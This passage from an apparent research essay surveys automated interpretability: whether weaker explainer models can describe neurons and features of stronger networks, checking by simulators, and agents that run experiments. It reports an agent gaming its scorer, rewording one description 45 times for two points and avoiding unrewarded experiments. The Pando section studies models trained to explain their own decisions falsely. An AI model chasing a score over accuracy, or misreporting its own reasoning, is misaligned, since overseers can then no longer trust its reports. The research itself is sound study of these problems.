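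The closest published designs each cover part of the grid of explainers and targets. He and colleagues varied both the explainer and the target, but none of their three general-purpose explainers is clearly weaker than any of the targets. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a single target, Llama-3.1-8B, and five trained explainers, each chosen to differ from the target as little as possible in architecture, size or training. One explainer has 70 billion parameters, but none is much smaller than the target.

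The experiment would be inexpensive for a research project. Public autoencoders already exist for the 2, 9 and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, which could serve as the targets. Testing five explainers on 500 features from each target, with three draws of examples per feature, would take 22,500 descriptions. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, writing them would cost about $5, and scoring them by detection and fuzzing about $285. Using a frontier model as an explainer would cost more.

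## Checking a description compared with writing one

A weaker explainer could try guessing, although premise 3 of the argument for a matching explainer is that it has no other route to a correct description. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but finding the factors takes much longer. Likewise, an explainer that usually misses a feature's pattern might find it once in 50 attempts, and a checker that recognises the good attempt can discard the other 49.

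Suppose each guess independently has a 2% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of k guesses is right is then 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18% for 10 guesses, 64% for 50 and 95% for 150. Real guesses are less independent, because a model that misses a pattern once will tend to miss it again. If the explainer can't form the concept at all, each guess has no chance of being right, or so small a chance that no practical number of guesses would be enough. The imagined chemistry feature might well be such a case.

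The checker can also fail. Suppose one of 50 guesses is right, and the checker's mistakes give each wrong guess a 5% chance of outscoring it. The right description then ranks first only 8% of the time (0.95⁴⁹). With ten guesses, one of them right, it would rank first 63% of the time, so extra guesses can hurt if the checker is unreliable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar warning about choosing the best of many chains of reasoning, since a weak checker may accept a flawed argument that happens to reach the correct answer.

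Checking works well in a case from image recognition. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, examined a neuron in ResNet-18. The images that activated it most strongly suggested two concepts, small round beards and a curly, dense coat. When the researchers tested both, the activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the curly coat, so they could reject the beards without knowing in advance which guess was better.

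### Transluce's method

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by guessing and checking.

1. They collected a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and split them into three parts, for writing descriptions, choosing between them and the final test. They then looked for the passages where each neuron was most active.
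2. They showed GPT-4o mini 10 to 20 of a neuron's strongest passages and asked for a description. They repeated this 50 times, changing the passages and the worked example in the prompt so that the guesses would differ.
3. A simulator scored each description on 25 other passages, of which 20 were strongly activating and five were random.
4. They kept the best of the 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained GPT-4o mini to produce such descriptions directly.
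5. The trained GPT-4o mini wrote 25 descriptions of every neuron, and they again kept the best. Writing and scoring cost about $0.046 per neuron.
6. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the winning descriptions of 8,000 neurons, which gave them a small explainer that they could run themselves.

One neuron was active in an English passage in capitals, a Russian sentence, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Choi and colleagues print five guesses at what activates it. Four scored 0.28 or less, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" at 0.01. The other, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", scored 0.86. An explainer with only one attempt would probably have produced something vague about technical text.

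The simulator had to use little compute because it processed 25 or 50 descriptions per neuron. Choi and colleagues trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two rounds. In the first round, they trained it to predict real activations from descriptions picked at random from GPT-4o mini's guesses. Many of these were presumably poor, so they used the resulting simulator to choose the best description for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on those descriptions.

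They also compared the method with a human expert. Four experts described some neurons, and the one with the highest scores, a member of the research team, then described 100. This expert could test drafts on the simulator and revise them. On passages not used to choose the descriptions, the trained GPT-4o mini averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, and the model scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

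The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and the model wrote 25, so some of the gap comes from the number of attempts. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar model, and may have interpreted that model's phrasing better than a person's. Choi and colleagues tested this by scoring the same descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted but did not train. The averages fell to 0.38 for the model and 0.34 for the expert. The model still scored higher, but the size of the drop shows that a score of 0.61 depends heavily on which simulator is used.

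### What more guesses bought

The average score of the best description rose with the number of guesses k along a power law with a ceiling, which is a curve of the form

score(k) = c − a / kᵇ

where c is the ceiling. Most of the gain came early. If b were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of guesses would halve the remaining distance to c. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 25 guesses, and it correctly predicted the averages for up to 50.

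After training on the highest-scoring descriptions, GPT-4o mini achieved with 50 guesses what the untrained model would need an estimated 150 to match. Training also raised the fitted ceiling, so the untrained model's ceiling was partly a limit of the explainer and not only of the neurons. But the same simulator did all the scoring, so the trained model may have learned the simulator's quirks as well as how to write better descriptions.

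Variety among the guesses seems to have mattered more than the care put into each one. Scores fell when the prompt contained more worked examples, and also when it told the model to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the guesses more alike, though they note that this can't explain why extra examples lowered scores even when the model made only one guess.

None of this shows a weaker model explaining a stronger one. GPT-4o mini, probably a more capable model than the target, supplied the original guesses. The 8B explainer that learned from them and the simulator both started out as copies of the target. Still, the trained 8B explainer scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini on 2,000 neurons, which means that training on the task can make up for some lack of size or general ability. To test premise 3, a model of about 1 billion parameters would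 have to write the guesses, score them and learn from the best ones, with the 8B model as the target.

### The checker needs to know things too

A simulator can only use a description that it understands. Paulo and colleagues gave one set of descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B to three scorers. The median scores were:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
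| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The larger scorers mostly gave higher scores to the same descriptions. The Llama 8B row duplicates that model's medians as an explainer, so the comparison between Llama 70B and Claude is safer. Claude did no better than Llama 70B at detection or fuzzing, but it did better at simulation, the more demanding test. Its simulation scores also agreed more closely with fuzzing scores on the same 100 features (a rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.69 for Llama 70B). That suggests Claude was applying the descriptions more accurately and not just giving higher scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found in 2023 that its simulators also improved with size but remained worse than people.

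A correct description can look wrong if the checker lacks the relevant knowledge, as with the feature for French cities. Suppose one simulator can identify Lyon as a French city and another cannot.

| | She | left | Paris | for | Lyon | today | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| "French cities", informed simulator | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.99 |
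| "French cities", uninformed simulator | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| "the word Paris", either simulator | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

Correlation ignores the difference between predicting 8 and predicting 10 for Paris, so with the uninformed simulator the correct description and the wrong one get exactly the same score. False beliefs are worse than missing knowledge because they can make the wrong description score higher. If a simulator treats Brussels as French and Lyon as not French, then on the sentence "She left Paris for Lyon via Brussels today" the correct description, "French cities", scores 0.42 and the wrong one, "the word Paris", scores 0.77. This checker will reject "French cities" however many times the explainer proposes it.

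The uninformed simulator needs only a list of French cities, though, which is much less than it would need to discover the pattern. So checking a description still looks easier than writing one in this case. Checking would be harder for the chemistry feature, because the simulator might need a table of measurements to apply even a correct description.

A weaker checker can handle an easier test, but worse descriptions can pass it. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" (query parameters are the part of a web address that requests specific data). The description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer saw either marked links or marked text that was mostly not a link. It scored 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature. A weak scorer could pass the fuzzing test without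 anyone learning which parts those are.

Ordinary language adds to the checker's work. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. If a neuron is described as responding to "mentions of pizza and related food items", the checker has to decide whether that includes lasagne or mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. A computer could apply a description written as a program, such as the colour-blind scientist's rule about red values, without having any concepts, but nobody knows how to write a short program for "deception".

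### An audit of GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a high score means that a description is accurate. They drew 300 of the descriptions that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or above. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. This gave two measures:

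- Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron. It averaged 0.64.
- Recall is the share of texts activating the neuron that fit the description. It averaged 0.50.

One neuron had the description "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). It averaged 0.56, against zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain real information. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so the higher-scoring descriptions among these 300 were no more accurate. The correlation may be weak partly because OpenAI's scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

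The audit includes an example of how a half-wrong description can get a perfect score. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages in OpenAI's procedure does, so the test almost always misses the error. When the tester writes sentences from the description, about half of them mention 2001, and the error is obvious because the neuron is inactive on those sentences.

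Measures of how well a description fits a neuron differ in which errors they catch. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether such measures respond when some of a concept's correct labels are removed or wrong ones are added. For neurons in the last layer of an image-recognition network, recall caught the missing labels 97% of the time but never caught the extra ones. Precision caught 99% of the extra labels but only 47% of the missing ones, and F1 caught at least 95% of each. Plain accuracy never caught the missing labels. A checker that relies on recall alone would therefore accept the overly broad description "place names" for the French-cities feature.

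GPT-3.5 is weaker than GPT-4, but it could still expose errors in GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL. To test a description such as "days of the week", GPT-3.5 only had to write sentences that mentioned them, and GPT-2 XL's activations then showed whether the description was right. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. This is good evidence that a weaker model can check a stronger one's work when it understands the description. However, GPT-3.5 could probably understand all of GPT-2 XL's concepts.

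The causal half of the audit used tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with the year 2000, copied the activations of some neurons from that run into the run on 2023, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001, as it should if those neurons carried the year. They chose neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, and by measuring which neurons were active on the relevant words and inactive on others.

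On every task except numbers, neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen by measurement did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. The descriptions therefore missed causal neurons that measurement could find. Huang and colleagues never found a task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, so it would have been hard to predict an effect on these tasks from even an accurate description of one neuron.

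OpenAI had its own causal test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaces a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the network's output probabilities move from their normal values. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change caused by replacing the activations with the neuron's average. A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means they do no better than the average. The test took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

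### Scoring well without reading the description

A scorer might also reach the right answers without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for rules that could do this on public test data. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, most passages were 17 tokens long. In 91.3% of the activating ones, the strongest activation was on the ninth token, in the centre. The marks therefore almost always included the centre in activating passages and almost never did in the others.

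Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, was 0.979. The language models that had scored the same tests were given the descriptions and reached 0.838. The stored results don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the models. A rule that used only the number of marks, and so didn't depend on their uncertain positions, scored 0.969.

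OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL have a different weakness, which is that they list the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly first. A rule that predicted activity on every token of those five passages and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it could not have used it. Still, the rule shows that a method can beat 0.160 by knowing which passages are active, without knowing which words in them matter.

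The models may still have used the descriptions. Only 16 fuzzing items for each scorer had marks whose position pointed to the wrong answer, and the models rarely chose that answer. Chen also built a cleaner set of passages for 49 features, with the strongest activation at a random position. On these, a commercial model called Jev, which chooses between fixed options instead of writing text, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both were clearly using the descriptions, though the scores again depended on which model did the scoring.

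A scorer trained on activations may learn to predict them without relying on the description. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same network trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The network trained with descriptions scored only 0.193 on the cleaner passages. Transluce trained its simulator on real activations, mostly from strongly activating passages, so some of its 0.61 may reflect general patterns in neuron activations. These patterns probably don't explain the gap between that score and the human expert's, because they would have helped both scores and Transluce's passages did not put the strongest activation in the centre.

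Rewording a description can change its score even when the meaning stays the same. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, individual features largely kept their simulation scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 for Pythia-160M and 0.93 for Apertus-8B. For fuzzing scores, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.27. Picking the best of 50 descriptions by a single fuzzing test might therefore select a phrasing that happened to score well.

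### What a rising score can show

A stronger scorer or easier passages can raise a score without improving the description. If the scorer and passages stay the same and the score rises well above what shuffled descriptions get, the new description carries more information about when the component is active. By that standard, the gain Transluce got from more guesses is real, because scores were only 0.04 lower on average on new passages and the model still outscored the expert with a different simulator.

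A description that scores well may not help people understand the component, because it could help a model predict activations through associations that no reader would notice. To test for this, OpenAI checked whether people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, and they did. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched the text that activated each feature. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So when one description scores much higher than another, people usually find it better too, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that small differences near the top mean very little.

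A correct description may score low because the scorer could not apply it. With a target like GPT-2 XL, researchers can check for this by scoring the same descriptions with a stronger model and seeing whether the ranking changes. When the target is the most capable network available, they have no stronger model to use, so they would have to break the description into terms the weaker scorer can apply, or let the scorer test the description on the network directly.

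## What experiments on the network add for a weaker explainer

An explainer that only reads examples depends on the passages researchers collected for it. If every passage that activates a feature contains "can't", the feature might respond to that word, to all contractions with "n't", or to negation in general, and the explainer can't tell which from the passages. An explainer that can run the network can write a sentence with "won't" and see whether the feature is active. It can also change an activation inside the network and see how the output changes.

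Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 do this in a loop.

1. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate descriptions.
2. For each candidate, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the candidate is right.
3. The target network processes the text, and GPT-5 receives the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the candidate, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
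5. Once it has accepted or rejected every candidate, or run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a final description.

For one feature in Qwen3-4B, a single attempt produced the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The loop tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes such excessive breadth as a common fault of automatic descriptions.

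GPT-5 can distinguish "can't" from "won't", so its first error came from a lack of evidence. A much weaker model could have run the same test and read the same result, so experiments might make up for some weakness in an explainer.

### What three experiments can settle

Suppose the passages contain only "can't" in lower case. That leaves open whether the feature is also active on "won't", "cannot" and "CAN'T". Each answer is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, and each fits a different description.

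| "won't" | "cannot" | "CAN'T" | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | "can't" in lower case |
| no | no | yes | "can't" in any case |
| no | yes | no | "can't" and "cannot" in lower case |
| no | yes | yes | "can't" and "cannot" in any case |
| yes | no | no | "n't" contractions in lower case |
| yes | no | yes | "n't" contractions in any case |
| yes | yes | no | "n't" contractions and "cannot" in lower case |
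| yes | yes | yes | "n't" contractions and "cannot" in any case |

Three experiments pick out one row. In general, k such experiments can separate up to 2ᵏ hypotheses, so 20 could separate about a million. An explainer that can't run the network has to guess the row, although a more capable one may guess better because it knows more about the patterns that networks tend to learn.

Real experiments are noisier. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about how a network computes. The average number is at least

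log(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim, and D* is the information per trial that separates the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α at 0.05 the numerator is 3.0, so a D* of 0.1 means at least 30 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

Whether D* is zero depends on which parts of the network the experimenter can record or set. The researchers built two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs, although one has loops in its wiring and the other doesn't. No number of input-output trials can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. In another family of small networks, even long recordings weren't enough, because the recordings depended only on the product of two hidden units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4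 therefore looked exactly like 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units directly could separate the two cases.

These limits hold for any reader of the results. Even a superhuman explainer could not separate the two cases from the recordings alone, but a simple program could if it were able to set one unit's value. This is the best theoretical reason to think that access to a network can matter more than the explainer's ability.

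### Hypotheses that the explainer never proposes

The same researchers then tested 223 claims about circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them by intervention. They wrote down each claim before testing it. Researchers can use experiments to choose among proposed descriptions, but someone has to propose the descriptions first.

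If the feature in the "can't" example responded only when a speaker refuses a request, all eight rows would be wrong, but the explainer would still settle on one of them after three experiments. Further tests would eventually show that this description was wrong, without revealing the right one. Likewise, a weak explainer could find organic reactions that leave the imagined chemistry feature inactive, and reject the label "organic chemistry", without ever finding the correct label. Rejecting the wrong label would still help a developer, who would be more cautious about a component marked "unexplained" than about one with a wrong label.

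An explainer can sometimes test every input of a simple kind instead of starting from a hypothesis. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent called DAFI that can put every token in the target's vocabulary into a short template, such as the word "The" followed by the token, and list the ones that activate a feature. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions that started from these lists scored 88.5% after refinement, compared with 91.4% for descriptions that started from stored passages. The lists sometimes included activating tokens that the stored passages lacked. Testing every token is practical only for features that depend on a word or two, because there are too many possible sentences to try them all.

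### Whether weaker explainers gain more

An explainer that writes its description in one attempt fails on some features. Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) suspect in *Multi-Shot AutoInterp*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, that the single attempt is partly to blame. Their language-model agents formed hypotheses about difficult features, tested them on new text and revised them. The resulting descriptions predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than current methods. One feature that the researchers had found opaque turned out to respond to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism.

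Ayonrinde also co-wrote the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The three researchers now think people could understand more features than they had believed. A gain of 7.7% is fairly modest, though, and it is still unclear how many difficult features would stay difficult however many attempts were made.

*SAGE* reports larger gains. The table gives averages over four layers of each target, with ten features per layer. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions in both conditions. Generative accuracy measures whether text written from a description activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the description predicts activations on other text.

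| Target | Generative, one attempt | Generative, loop | Predictive, one attempt | Predictive, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The loop consists of writing text that should activate the feature, so it unsurprisingly helped most on the measure that tests this.

If experiments made up for an explainer's weakness, weaker explainers should gain more from them than stronger ones. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had three models describe features of Gemma 2 models and then refine each description up to four times. They ranked all the versions on seven measures and counted how often the first one ranked highest.

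| Explainer | Features | First attempt best | A refined version best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The weakest model gained least, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that weaker models may fail to refine their hypotheses in any meaningful way. The figures flatter refinement for all three. With four refined versions against one original, a refined version would win 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Claude beat that by two features out of 60, and GPT-4o mini fell well short of it, which suggests that its revisions were often worse than its first attempt. (If the four revisions were nearly copies of each other, the figure to beat would be lower than 80%.)

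### The ability that the loop itself requires

These agents are modeled on an earlier one, MAIA, which explains components of image-recognition networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how MAIA gives a vision-language model a set of tools for experiments. MAIA can find the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and log its results. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, for example, MAIA can remove the grass and test the neuron again. The researchers also built synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to those from an earlier single-attempt method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools.

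MAIA ran on GPT-4V. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested it on three open models with 7 to 19 billion parameters, and none worked well. The models wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts, and could take only one image at a time. A better interface might fix some of these failures, as it might fix Llama-3.2-1B's formatting errors, but they suggest that running the loop at all takes some minimum ability.

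Above that minimum, ability still matters, even when explainers have equal access to experiments. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten current agents the reverse task of finding the best feature for a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. Each agent searched 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B by writing test sentences and comparing activations. Overall scores ranged from 50.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 65.8 for Kimi K3, compared with 85.6 for features that human experts had selected. The agents' ranking closely matched a general index of model capability, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

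Some of the agents designed good tests but misread the results. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate on the phrase "Copycat killer". The activation was 44, compared with 33 on a sentence about real cats, so the agent correctly concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat" and dropped it. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English one (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). A weaker explainer would probably make such mistakes more often, but simple software could catch this one by comparing the two activations.

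An explainer can also improve with practice, without any change to its model. DAFI, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stores lessons from its successful revisions. After 120 features, its descriptions passed every test on 92% of new features, up from 58%. The lessons also improved its scores on a different target network. A weaker explainer might be able to use lessons that a stronger one wrote, but Liu, Li and colleagues did not try this.

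### An audit of 50 descriptions

In a LessWrong post about a project from the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at what goes wrong without experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring descriptions in one attempt. They judged 19 of the 50 descriptions faulty.

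| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed the feature's response to paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature mainly predicts the next word | 7 | Missed that the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

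Experiments could expose most of these faults, so the researchers gave Haiku tools for writing test sentences, sampling weaker activations and amplifying a feature. The agent did correct some errors. For example, it found that a feature Delphi had linked to the preposition "on" actually responded to nouns related to television. But on 27 features the agent's average score was 81.6%, no better than Delphi's 83.8%.

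Part of the problem was the scoring. Interpretability experts using the same kinds of experiment averaged only 67.6%. One of them described a feature as active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description got a detection score of 59%, while Delphi's shorter one, the phrase "so far", got 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the more careful descriptions had qualifications that the scoring model couldn't apply. The agent also tailored its work to the scorer. It reworded its description of one feature 45 times to gain two points, without running another experiment. It rarely amplified features, because evidence about their effects didn't raise its score.

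A weaker explainer would face the same incentive, and a weaker scorer could discard a right answer that its experiments had found.

### Describing features by what they do to the output

The seven descriptions that missed a feature's role in predicting the next word show why an explainer should also look at outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' Token Change method does this by amplifying a feature and recording which tokens become more likely. DAFI repeats the process, choosing new prompts and intervention strengths and revising the description after each round. DAFI scored 66.7% on 100 features, against 27.8% for Token Change, on a measure of how well the description covers the tokens that the feature promotes, and used about 150 times as much text per feature.

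Liu, Li and colleagues then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both were reliable. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of the features. For 63.7%, the meanings differed but were clearly connected, as in a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The researchers found no connection for the other 7%, such as a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry".

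This kind of evidence could suit a weak explainer, as Paulo and colleagues suggested, because the explainer need only recognise a list of place names. Amplifying the chemistry feature might promote the names of particular products, and a weak explainer could report that accurately. The report would describe the feature's effect on the network's output, but not when the feature becomes active or why. Lists of promoted tokens would also reveal little about a feature whose effect takes many sentences to appear.

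### Pando

An explainer may not need to look inside a model that will truthfully explain its own decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what tools for looking inside a model add when the model won't explain itself truthfully. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. They trained a third of the copies to explain their rule truthfully, a third to explain it falsely, and a third without explanations.

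GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one extra tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage GPT-4.1 got right.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
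| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching and gradients added about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable improvement. Relevance patching and gradients both estimate how much each fact influences the decision, so they can substitute for interventions and take less computation. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were present and their values.

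Zhong and colleagues also prove that any tool can raise an explainer's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the explainer already has. A tool that provides 0.005 units of this information can therefore add at most five percentage points, however capable the explainer is.

One of the best performers was a program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their votes, without using a language model or the network's internals. It scored between 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The program had a large advantage because its designers built in the fact that the rule was a decision tree, and this helped more than most of the internal tools did.

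Pando doesn't test the full loop, because the explainer couldn't choose its own cases. If it could have, four questions would have been enough to find the fact that decides a one-fact rule, by changing half of the facts still in question each time. The results may also depend on how Zhong and colleagues trained their models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such test models are.

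### Pitfalls in judging the agents

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested an agent, Claude Opus 4.1, on six circuits that other researchers had already explained, in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. The agent chose its own experiments, including replacing a component's activations with those from another prompt, and made about 14 tool calls per component. A one-shot version of Claude that received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment matched the published explanations about as well. The comparison therefore showed no detectable benefit from letting the agent choose its experiments.

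The comparison is itself imperfect, partly because the published explanations can be wrong. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) was supposed to attend to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of the 150 texts checked. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits, and could list its heads and their roles without running any experiments. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results for that circuit, Claude's accuracy hardly changed until the noise made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. So Claude was using the evidence, but memory may have helped it when the evidence was noisy. An explainer facing a new and more capable network would have no published explanation to remember.

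One proposed check needs no published answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups of heads that human experts had proposed scored between 0.02 and 0.21 in five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. A weak explainer could run this check on a network whose concepts it lacked and learn which parts are interchangeable, but not what they do.

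### The untested case

No published study appears to have let a weaker explainer intervene on a stronger network. GPT-5 ran the *SAGE* experiments on models with at most 20 billion parameters, Claude Opus 4.1 studied LLaMA-7B and smaller models, and GPT-5.1 studied Gemma-2-2B. Even GPT-4o mini was much more capable than most of the Gemma 2 models it described. The nearest case is the chess study, because AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster. However, the grandmasters only studied its moves and could not experiment on it.

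The hope that experiments will make up for an explainer's weakness is therefore based on extrapolation. The mathematics supports it for choosing between known hypotheses, because the result of a test doesn't depend on who reads it. The evidence on refinement suggests otherwise, since GPT-4o mini gained the least and small open models couldn't run MAIA properly.

An experiment that varies both the explainer and the target could test this directly by having every explainer describe each feature twice, once from examples alone and once with experiments. Software could handle the code and compare the activations, so the small models would only have to propose descriptions and test sentences. If experiments make up for a weaker explainer, the gap between small and large explainers should shrink when all of them can experiment. The test should also include features whose pattern the small models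 never propose from examples alone, because premise 3 depends on those features.

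## Whether similarity to the network matters more than capability

Some explainers infer what a component represents from example texts. Researchers have also trained explainers that take the target's activations as direct input and describe them in words. An explainer of this second kind can be far more capable than its target and still perform poorly, because it has to interpret another network's activations.

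### How an explainer takes in activations

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers before its first layer. Researchers can give an explainer model a question with a gap, such as "What does ▢ mean at layer 12?", and fill the gap with a list of numbers from another network. The explainer processes that list as if it were a word. Models usually answer such questions badly at first, so researchers fine-tune the explainer, which means continuing its training on examples of the task.

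*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses this method to describe features. A feature's direction is such a list of numbers, so the researchers put it in the gap and trained the explainer to produce the feature's Neuronpedia description. The explainer could then describe a new feature from its direction, without any passages that activate it.

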